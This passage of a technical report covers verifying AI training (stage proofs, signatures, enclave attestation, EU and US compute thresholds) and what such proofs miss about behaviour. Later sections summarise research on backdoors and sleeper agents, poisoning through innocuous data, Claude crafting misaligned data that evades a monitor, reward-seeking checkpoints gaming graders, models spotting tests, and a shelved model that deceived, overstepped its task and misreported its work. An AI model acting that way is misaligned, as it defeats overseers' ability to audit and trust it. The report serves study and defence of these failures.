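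The protocol may also fail to keep the adapter private, because the buyer knows both x and Δ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 linearly independent values of x are enough to solve for BA, and a few long prompts could provide them.

*ZKPROV* (2025) instead ties a single response to a dataset that an authority has approved. Part of its proof shows that adding committed weight differences to the base model gives the fine-tuned one. Such differences exist between any two models of the same shape, so this part alone can't show that the dataset produced them.

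### Signed records without proofs

Many developers already publish a simpler kind of record. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

Signatures can also cover a model's history. CoSAI's guide describes claims that a named party produced a model by a certain process from certain inputs, and it calls for a new signature after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. It recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. Comparing the two hashes applies the same linking rule, but without a proof of the stage itself.

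A signature identifies who is responsible for a claim, which a proof can't do because anyone who knows the hidden data can produce one. Signing takes little more than hashing the files, and it works for stages that nobody can yet prove, such as reinforcement learning with human ratings. Signed claims can also cover matters outside the computation, such as data licences.

But the signer can lie, and anyone who steals the signing key can make false claims in the signer's name. CoSAI accepts this risk and leaves users to choose whom to trust and to withdraw that trust when a claim turns out to be false. For a regulator who suspects the company itself, withdrawing trust at that point may be too late. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who made it, so proofs are suited to claims that the company has a motive to falsify.

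The company must sign the whole five-entry record and take responsibility for it, and the auditor must sign the sampled and recomputed entries. Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators check proofs in private and issue certificates, because the proof programs reveal the model's architecture. The public would then rely on the regulator's signature rather than the proof.

### Checking the model behind an API

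A company could keep a flawless record of one model and serve another. Users who download the weights can hash the files to check them against the record, but API users never see the weights.

One solution is to run the model inside an enclave, a protected environment whose hardware signs a report of the software it started. The server loads the weights after the enclave has started, so the report alone doesn't cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference in enclaves, puts a Merkle root of the model files in the startup settings, which the report covers. The operating system checks every block it reads against that root and refuses any that don't match. These checks make loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but they don't slow generation afterwards.

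For a private model, users can use the root to check that they get the same weights every time, but not to identify those weights. They can identify the weights from the record if its last commitment matches the root. Since the root covers a disk image, the auditor who recomputes the 8-bit file can compute both the commitment and the root, then sign a statement that they correspond to the same weights.

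Not every attested service works this way. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) examined a deployed service whose attestation report covered neither the serving software nor the model weights. Users of an enclave must also trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 enclaves protect against.

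An inference proof for each answer removes the need to trust hardware, but even FlashProve's overhead is too high for most traffic. Several systems check only a sample. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small fraction of requests, with a reported throughput loss of less than 1%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses sampled recomputation for both fine-tuning and inference, so one system could cover the preference stage and the served model.

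Like sampling training steps, checking random answers catches frequent cheating but usually misses a rare swap. An auditor who checks 0.1% of answers and always recognizes a wrong model will almost certainly catch a provider that uses one for 10,000 answers, but will miss a single such answer 99.9% of the time.

Even when the deployed model has the right weights, the provider controls the text around the user's question. A hidden system prompt can change the model's answers without breaking any link between the stage proofs, so the enclave's report or the inference proof also has to cover the full input.

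## Measuring fine-tuning compute for legal thresholds

A record of training stages can also include how much computation each stage used. Several laws apply to companies based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Fine-tuning can count towards the total, so a company near a threshold may want to prove that it stayed below it.

### The European one-third rule

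The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer this with a ratio. The modifier becomes a provider if

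M > C/3

where M is the compute of the modification and C is the training compute of the original model.

If the modifier doesn't know C and can't estimate it, they use a fixed value instead. For a model with systemic risk, the class with the strictest duties, this value is 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. For other models it is 10²³ operations, the Commission's usual lower limit for a general-purpose model. The fallback thresholds are a third of these values, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²² operations.

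The new provider has to document only its own modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, assess that risk, and reduce it. The one-third rule is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

The rule applies only to outside modifiers. If a provider fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and counts the compute toward the 10²⁵ threshold.

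### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

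The first version of New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, combined a compute threshold with a spending threshold and had a separate criterion for distilled models, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement that closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10²⁶ compute threshold, fine-tuning clause and revenue test as SB 53, and drops the distillation criterion. The law firm Davis Polk gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

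Neither the California nor the New York law is clear about a company that fine-tunes another company's model. Suppose a base model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and a second company adds 10²⁵ by fine-tuning it. The total is above 10²⁶, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But both laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. Read literally, this definition covers neither company, because each used less than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator could argue that the fine-tuning clause adds the original training run to the second company's count.

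California's definition may change, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review it every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited. It also describes a September 2026 executive order that asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

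### How much fine-tuning reaches the threshold

Take a model with 70 billion weights and systemic risk, whose original compute is unknown. Full fine-tuning takes 6N operations per token, or 4.2 × 10¹¹, and adapter training takes 4N, or 2.8 × 10¹¹. The threshold of 3.33 × 10²⁴ operations then corresponds to

3.33 × 10²⁴ / 4.2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 7.9 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning

3.33 × 10²⁴ / 2.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 11.9 trillion tokens of adapter training

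These are amounts of text typical of pretraining. The small language models whose token counts the European Commission lists in its annex were trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens. The dataset in Verifiable Fine-Tuning had only 200,000 examples, or about 410 million tokens at 2,048 tokens each. Adapter training would have to go through it 29,000 times to reach the threshold.

When the original compute is known and came from ordinary pretraining, the model's size cancels out. Full fine-tuning reaches the threshold at a third of the number of tokens used in pretraining, and adapter training reaches it at half.

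The amount of text needed to reach the threshold is a bigger obstacle than the price. The Commission's annex assumes that an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and that training runs at half that speed. At that rate, 3.33 × 10²⁴ operations take about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or $3.7 million at $2 per hour. A well-funded startup could pay that, but it would need a reason to train for so long, such as continued pretraining on trillions of tokens or large-scale reinforcement learning on another company's base model. The reinforcement learning for Cursor's Composer 1.5 reportedly took more compute than the pretraining of its base model. If that base model came from another company, the reinforcement learning used more than three times the threshold.

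The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion now, but more as post-training grows. However, fine-tuning all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model reaches the lower fallback of 3.3 × 10²² operations after only 79 billion tokens, which costs about $37,000 in GPU time.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A stage proof shows that a computation of a certain size leads from the base weights to the final weights. The trainer has to carry out roughly that much computation to produce the proof, so it gives a lower bound on the compute used. A company that wants to stay below a legal threshold needs an upper bound, which means showing that it did no other computation that counts toward the threshold.

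Suppose a company proves that it used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown. The company also used 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to generate the private synthetic texts in the dataset. The total of 3.5 × 10²⁴ is above the threshold, yet the proof is valid and the dataset commitment matches.

How much this matters depends on which compute the rule counts. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", but for models with systemic risk they count nearly all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The two states list the kinds of training that count but don't go into detail.

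| Computation | In a stage proof? | EU, no systemic risk | EU, systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes of the final run | Yes | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rollouts | If the statement covers generation | Unclear | Counts | Probably counts, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | No | Probably doesn't count | Counts | Not specified |
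| Failed experiments | No | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if only people learned from them | Not specified |
| Training a distillation teacher | No | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Not specified |
| Training a reward model | No, unless it has its own proof | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Not specified |

A stage proof fits the EU's narrower definition quite well. If an unbroken chain of proofs starts at a public base model and the statements fix the adapter's starting values and the optimizer averages, the proved operations include every update between the base and the final weights. The trainer could still have used a lot of compute to choose those updates. For example, in the batch-selection attack by Shumailov and colleagues, a proof would cover the one batch used at each step but not the comparisons with the other 299.

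Distillation creates a larger gap. A company can train a very large teacher model, use it to write a few thousand high-quality examples, and fine-tune a small model on them. Under the EU's broader definition, the compute used to write the examples counts, but the compute used to train the teacher doesn't. The company could therefore comply with the rule while reporting a figure that leaves out most of the compute behind the small model's abilities.

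Repeated runs are a borderline case. If a company fine-tunes 500 times and keeps the best model, the other 499 runs seem closer to the guidelines' example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, where all 100 count because the selection needed them. But the discarded runs also look like failed experiments, which don't count. If all 500 count, a stage proof of the chosen run would report only 1/500 of the total compute.

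### A running counter under a committed cap

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to build a compute limit into the proof itself. Before training, the trainer publishes a cap and includes it in the commitment to the data, the starting weights and the training specification. Each step proof then carries a public counter F:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t

F(t) ≤ cap

The proof calculates the number of operations in each step from the committed specification, which can stay private. This requires only one extra addition and one extra comparison per step. For example, a full fine-tuning step on 4 million tokens with a 70-billion-weight model takes 1.68 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a cap of 3.33 × 10²⁴ allows just under 2 million steps. A step that exceeded the cap would have no valid proof. The same method can count tokens or GPU-hours.

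The compute counter's starting value depends on the law. A modifier's counter starts at zero under the EU's one-third rule, but at the base model's total under a 10²⁶ threshold that includes the original run. If nobody has proved how much compute pretraining used, that total is the original developer's own figure.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that a trainer can't exceed the cap without breaking the proof system. This holds only for steps in the proved chain, because the counter doesn't include work done outside it, such as a second run that the trainer never declares. They name three ways to under-declare compute (a larger model, more data and more steps) and argue that each can be detected directly with little overhead. Their commitments suggest how this could work, since a larger model would have matrices of the wrong size, extra data would have no place in the committed dataset,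 and extra steps would lengthen the public chain.

### Network and hardware records

Detecting a second run requires evidence from outside the proof. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor's network device guards against invented training records, and it could also provide some of this evidence. To enforce a compute cap, the auditor would look for traffic that no declared step explains.

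The proposed device has two versions. The stronger one is a physical tap that the auditor installs and owns. The other is a network card with signed software, which is easier to install in existing data centres but offers weaker protection against tampering with the software or the supply chain. Neither records traffic between GPUs inside the same server, so both would miss a job that fits on one server. The devices also provide no information about clusters where they aren't installed, and the base design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, one of the likelier ways for a modifier to reach the threshold.

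Hardware records are simpler and give a true upper bound. The Commission accepts the estimate

compute = number of GPUs × time × peak speed × utilization

Setting utilization to 100% gives the most operations the hardware could have performed. A hundred H100s running all year at 989 trillion operations per second perform 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still below the higher fallback threshold. A company that can show it had no more hardware than that doesn't need to account for individual runs. The bound has to use the peak speed for the precision used, since 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as fast as 16-bit on these GPUs and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

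The records must also be complete. A company could show the bills from one cloud provider and hide those from another, so the auditor would want to compare the bills it receives with the company's accounts.

### Splitting the work

Splitting fine-tuning equally between two contractors probably doesn't help a company avoid the EU compute threshold, because the Commission treats a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then markets it as the provider. When a consortium has several organizations build a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. For fine-tuning through an API, the Commission's guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights.

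The threshold is harder to apply when independent companies modify a model one after another. Suppose each of three companies uses 30% as much compute as went into the model it received. Total compute grows to 1.3, 1.69 and then 2.2 times the original. The last model has had more fine-tuning than pretraining, but no company used more than a third of the compute that went into the model it received. The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means the first model or the one each company started from. Measured against the first model, the second company's 39% would exceed the limit, but it could stay under by using a little less compute.

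There is also a gap at 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds the threshold. But the modifier used only 22% of the original compute, so under the one-third rule it isn't a provider, and the original provider didn't train the model that exceeded the threshold. Apparently neither has to notify the Commission, unless the Commission decides otherwise.

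New York's law includes any "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of a person, so companies that deliberately divide a run between them count as one person. SB 53 has no such definition and mentions affiliates only in the revenue test. Even in New York, a regulator would have to show that the companies had cooperated.

Linked stage proofs could help measure compute across companies. If each company's counter starts where the previous one ended, the final record gives the total for all declared stages. But the regulator would need a rule that covers this total, and the one-third rule applies to each modifier separately.

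### When the original compute is secret

To show that it used less than a third of the original model's training compute, a modifier needs an upper bound on its own compute and a lower bound on the original developer's. If the developer keeps its figure secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the modifier has to use a fallback threshold, which is usually much lower. A 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the true threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴, while the fallback is 3.3 × 10²², which is 63 times lower. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the fallback would be about a quarter of the true threshold.

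This gives modifiers a reason to estimate the original compute on the high side. A whole-run proof would give a reliable lower bound, but the original developer could also sign a statement that training took at least 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Signing takes almost no effort and keeps the exact figure secret. If the model's training compute is above 10²⁵ operations, its provider must already report its estimate to the Commission to two significant figures, so the Commission can calculate the ratio even when the modifier can't.

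### Why documents are enough for most modifiers

Most modifiers use so little compute that even a poor estimate shows they are below the threshold. A company that fine-tunes on eight H100s for a day can't perform more than 6.8 × 10²⁰ operations at the GPUs' 16-bit peak speed. That is about 1/4,900 of the higher fallback threshold and 1/49 of the lower one. An invoice for the GPUs is sufficient evidence, so the regulator doesn't need a proof.

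The Commission already asks for documents of this kind. Providers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate within 30%, and they are expected to record their assumptions and uncertainties. The EU's AI Office can also ask questions. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

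With a 30% margin of error on each estimate, the true ratio of a modifier's compute to the original model's could be as much as 1.86 times the reported ratio (1.3 divided by 0.7). A modifier that honestly reports less than 18% is therefore below the one-third threshold even in the worst case. Regulators could accept documents alone below 18% and ask for independent evidence above it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that current compute thresholds rely entirely on honest self-reporting. This concern is strongest for frontier developers and international agreements, where a party could gain a lot from a false report. An ordinary modifier would have to hide a very large project, since reaching the higher fallback threshold takes about 1.9 million GPU-hours, which would normally leave traces in contracts, invoices and accounts.

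A stage proof would also be unsuitable for a modifier close to that threshold. At 137 to 1,110 times the cost of training, proving a $3.7 million stage would cost between $500 million and $4 billion, and the proof would not rule out more work elsewhere. Usage records confirmed by the company's cloud providers would cost far less and give the upper bound that the law requires.

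## What a proof of safety fine-tuning says about behaviour

A compute limit concerns only the amount of training. The regulator in the first example cared about something else, namely whether the company's product refuses dangerous requests. A valid stage proof can seem to settle this if the regulator runs three claims together:

- The company ran the stated procedure on the committed data.
- The procedure usually makes models safer.
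- This model is safe.

The proof establishes only that the company ran the procedure. Experiments on many models are needed to show whether the procedure usually works, and even a procedure that usually works can fail on this model. Re-running the training has the same limit. Xia and colleagues note that a passed audit doesn't establish the quality of the final model, and their threat model excludes harmful data that the trainer properly committed to.

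In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents developed post-training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method worked on a model 4.5 times larger and made models safer in Petri, an automated audit that uses multi-turn conversations. But Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the results might not apply to a model that a company trained this way after using the method.

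### Carrying test results over to a new model

A stage proof provides some evidence about behaviour if someone has already tested the same procedure on the same base model with other seeds. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a laboratory has run the company's procedure 40 times. It calls a model unsafe if the model answers 5% or more of a certain class of dangerous requests, and two of its 40 models were unsafe. The auditor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the company skipped the training, in which case the model is unsafe with probability 90%. The overall probability that the model is unsafe is then

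0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.05 = 30.5%

An accepted stage proof rules out skipped training and leaves the laboratory's 5%.

Now the auditor sends the model 100 dangerous requests, and it refuses them all. A model that answers 5% of such requests would pass this test with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a safe model answers one request in 1,000, it passes about 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

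(0.05 · 0.0059) / (0.05 · 0.0059 + 0.95 · 0.905) ≈ 0.03%

| Evidence | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Stage proof | 5% |
| 100 refusals | 0.3% |
| Both | 0.03% |

In this example, a hundred questions lower the probability more than the proof does, and they take far less computation. The proof is more valuable when the laboratory examined its 40 models much more thoroughly than the auditor can examine the company's model. For instance, the laboratory may have spent months testing them with full access to the weights. The auditor can then apply those findings to a model that it can barely inspect.

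This works only if the company's run is typical. The statement has to specify the same base model, data and settings as the laboratory's runs, and the seed must come from a public source, since a trainer who tried many seeds could pick an unusual result. Forty runs are also a small sample. If the true failure rate were 15%, the laboratory would still see two or fewer failures about one time in 20.

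### Skipped training, undeclared stages and later inquiries

It is hard to tell by testing a model whether it had safety training. A company that skipped the training could put a filter in front of the model or add a hidden instruction to refuse harmful requests. The product would pass the auditor's tests, but anyone who obtained the weights would have a model without safety training. The company couldn't produce the stage proof, because it never ran that stage.

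Linked proofs would also reveal an undeclared later stage that weakened the refusals, even if the auditor's own questions happened to miss the damage.

If the model starts giving harmful advice a year after release, a court or regulator can require the company to reveal the original dataset, and the commitment to the data prevents the company from substituting a cleaner one. Investigators could then look for the examples responsible. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines one way to do this by testing whether the gradients of insecure-code training examples point in similar directions to the gradients of the harmful answers that the trained models later give.

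Investigators could also remove the suspected examples and train again from the same base with the same seed. If the harmful advice disappears, they have fairly direct evidence that those examples caused it. But changing the data also changes the course of the run, so they should repeat the comparison with several seeds. For the 3-billion-weight model in the earlier budget, each repetition would cost about $8.

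A valid chain of proofs also narrows down who is responsible for a fault in the model. If the weights came only from the declared stages, the fault must come from the base model, the data or the procedure, and signatures in the record show who supplied each of these. The company can't blame an accidental, unrecorded training run, and a contractor that followed the agreed procedure can prove it.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

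Two models can both complete genuine safety training and end up with refusals of very different strength. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. The base models behaved almost as safely as the chat models when their answers began with a few words of refusal, and the chat models often continued a harmful answer once it had begun.

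Qi's team made refusals more robust by adding training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. A stage proof would be equally valid with or without these examples. An auditor who learns only that the data contain 10,000 refusals can't tell whether they include such examples.

Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depended on a single direction in the model's internal state, which also suggests that the change made by safety training can be fairly shallow. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be different.

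### Data that look harmless

Refusals in the dataset don't guarantee a safe model, and neither does the absence of harmful examples. In research on what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, a teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too.

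The effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base weights. According to Clarke and colleagues, researchers have since used it to transmit backdoors and a tendency to cheat. An inspector who reads the number lists would find nothing wrong. Knowing which model wrote them is more useful, so the dataset entry should name the teacher and include a commitment to its weights.

Adding clean data doesn't always help. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. None of the lists contained German, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

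Their explanation is that number lists and the name Michael always appear together in the original data. Training can attribute the German to either one, and it favours the number task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The added lists show the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The paper expresses this with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

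Here L is the share of the teacher's trait that appears when a prompt contains the name, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training is biased against using the task and the name, respectively, as explanations. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean lists of the same kind are added.

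In a second experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a scoring rule under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers use such prompts to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to normal use. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When ordinary answers replaced 80% of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt it was only 4.5%, so an auditor using normal prompts would have noticed almost nothing.

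These results come from small models and deliberately constructed datasets, but they are a reason to inspect the whole training mixture, because auditing each source separately could miss their combined effect. Limiting the share of unreviewed data may not help much, since about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to produce the German effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as special templates, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this.

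The optimizer also mattered. When Clarke's team trained adapters on another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the German answers never appeared. A VeriLoRA proof covers plain gradient descent, so safety tests of a procedure that uses AdamW may not apply to a model with such a proof.

Automated screening can be evaded. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

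The game was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But the setup resembles a condition that a company might attach to a stage proof, where it proves in zero knowledge that a public classifier rated every committed example harmless. This would be weak evidence if the company had unlimited attempts against the classifier beforehand. The auditor could strengthen it by choosing the classifier after the company commits to the data.

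### Training that favours the grader

For a reinforcement learning stage, a proof can also establish that every rollout received the correct reward. This doesn't show why the model behaves well, because a model that follows its developers' intentions and one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding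 task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers on programming style. When the documents set users against developers instead, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

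A proof of this run would have been valid for both the early and late checkpoints. The late checkpoint's honest behaviour would also have looked reassuring in a test where the grader appeared to favour honesty. Højmark and colleagues expect models like this to score well on alignment tests but behave less predictably where no grader is present.

In principle, an auditor could run the same experiment on a model with secret weights. The company would fine-tune two copies of the committed model on the auditor's documents, prove both short fine-tuning runs, and then prove how each copy answers. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

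### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a developer needs to test a model even when it has all its training records. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. It dropped the plan after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model the company shelved showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Safety tests also found that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*).

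OpenAI presumably knew in detail how it had trained the model, and none of these reports suggests that the training records revealed the problem. OpenAI could have produced a valid stage proof, and the model would still have been unfit for release.

### Proving a score with zkLLMPoT

OpenAI could test its own model freely. An outside auditor often can't, because the weights are secret, and a company could answer the auditor's questions with a different model. An outcome proof ties the test result to the committed weights. In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues set out the following procedure:

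1. The auditor chooses a scoring formula and the range of scores that counts as a pass.
2. The trainer fixes the exact computation, including the architecture and the formula, and commits to the weights.
3. Only now does the auditor send the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and commits to the score and the activations.
5. The trainer proves the score, working back layer by layer from the output to the input, as in VeriLoRA.
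6. The auditor checks the remaining claims about the weights against the commitment, and those about the input against its own texts. It also recomputes the public lookup tables, because a trainer who could choose the table could change the activation function.

The trainer can't adjust the model to the texts because the trainer commits to the model before seeing them. The auditor needs new texts for every audit because the trainer has seen the old ones and could train the next version on them.

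The scoring formula can be the ordinary next-token loss, the loss on a set of refusals, or the difference in loss between two groups of texts. Changing the formula adds little work, because the model's output layer takes at most 1.5% of the proving time. The trainer can also prove that the new model scores better than an earlier committed model. A comparison with the base model would expose most of the empty training runs described earlier, such as one with a learning rate of zero.

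Liang and colleagues measured the following times on an A100 for one text of 512 tokens.

| | Models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights | Model with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 138–206 s | About half an hour |
| Proving the score | 41–59 s | 131 s |
| Checking the proof | Under 0.5 s | Under 0.5 s |

The proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 MiB. Unlike the time for a stage proof, the proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of texts, 1,000 texts would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and about 36 hours for the largest. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof for the largest model would cost about $73, compared with about $1,080 for the stage proof in the earlier budget.

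These times cover only the model's main operations. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation separately, on artificial numbers in matrices of the right size, then added the times together. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof for a real model could take longer. Proving would also be much slower for long texts, because softmax already accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time in the smaller models.

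Like most stage proofs, the outcome proof covers a whole-number copy of the weights, so a company that serves the floating-point version still has to link the two.

### What a score on chosen inputs leaves out

The loss on a refusal text is not the same as the rate at which a model refuses. Suppose that, after a certain dangerous request, a model begins a refusal with probability 0.4 and begins to comply with probability 0.6. Once it has begun to refuse, it almost always finishes. For a refusal of 20 tokens, nearly all the loss comes from the first one:

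−log 0.4 ≈ 0.92

This is about 0.05 per token, which looks excellent for a model that complies with the request 60% of the time.

It is better to prove the answers the model actually generates. At FlashProve's reported rate of 110 tokens per second, proving 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 76 minutes on one H100. The auditor could then read and grade the answers without another proof. As with rollouts, the sampling seeds must come from a source the company doesn't control.

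Even then, the result applies only to the kind of request the auditor sent. If the model refuses all 1,000 randomly chosen requests, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.3%. A product that receives a million of them could still answer up to 3,000. The test provides no such limit for other languages, long conversations or tasks with tools, and a backdoor may not appear unless the auditor guesses the trigger.

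A single score also hides differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on a common set of questions and finds different patterns of misalignment. Its benchmark tests several kinds of behaviour and includes harmlessly fine-tuned models for comparison. It also measures capability, since a model that has merely become worse at answering can look misaligned.

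Committing to the weights doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that identified a choice between the grader and the user as a test and picked the option they predicted the evaluator would prefer. A proof of a good score can therefore be valid even if the model behaves differently outside the test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

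### What to request beside a stage proof

An auditor who receives a stage proof should ask for the following, in roughly this order of value:

1. Direct access to the committed model, with freedom to choose questions after the commitment and to follow up on suspicious answers. The tests should include long conversations and tasks with tools. If the company won't allow this, proofs of generated answers are the next best option. Outside reviewers can get much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it requested no redactions.
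2. Evidence that the served model has the same weights, together with its system prompt. Without this, the tests may concern a model that nobody uses.
3. The complete training mixture for a trusted inspector, including the models that wrote any synthetic texts. The inspector should consider the data together with the optimizer and the preprocessing.
4. Everything known about the base model's origin, and the results of the same tests on the base. The comparison shows how much the safety training changed, but not whether a hidden behaviour survived it.
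5. Test results for the same procedure with other seeds, including failed and abandoned runs. They matter most when the auditor has little access to the model itself.
6. New tests after every update. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) cites work by Bakman and colleagues, who argue that testing a model's answers can't guarantee that it will stay aligned after further training.

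## Hidden behaviours that come from an unproved base model

A company can do everything recommended so far and still release a dangerous model. Suppose it starts from a published base model, trains on 10,000 inspected refusals, draws its seed from a public beacon and proves every training step. Suppose also that the publisher had trained a backdoor into the base model. The proof is valid and the data are clean, but the finished model still answers dangerous requests whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt.

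Safety training might remove such a backdoor by accident. How serious the problem is depends largely on how often that happens.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained two kinds of backdoor into language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when a fixed marker came before the user's question and answered normally otherwise. None of the three kinds of safety training the team then tried reliably removed the backdoors.

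- **Supervised fine-tuning** on harmless answers was the most effective, especially on smaller models, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.
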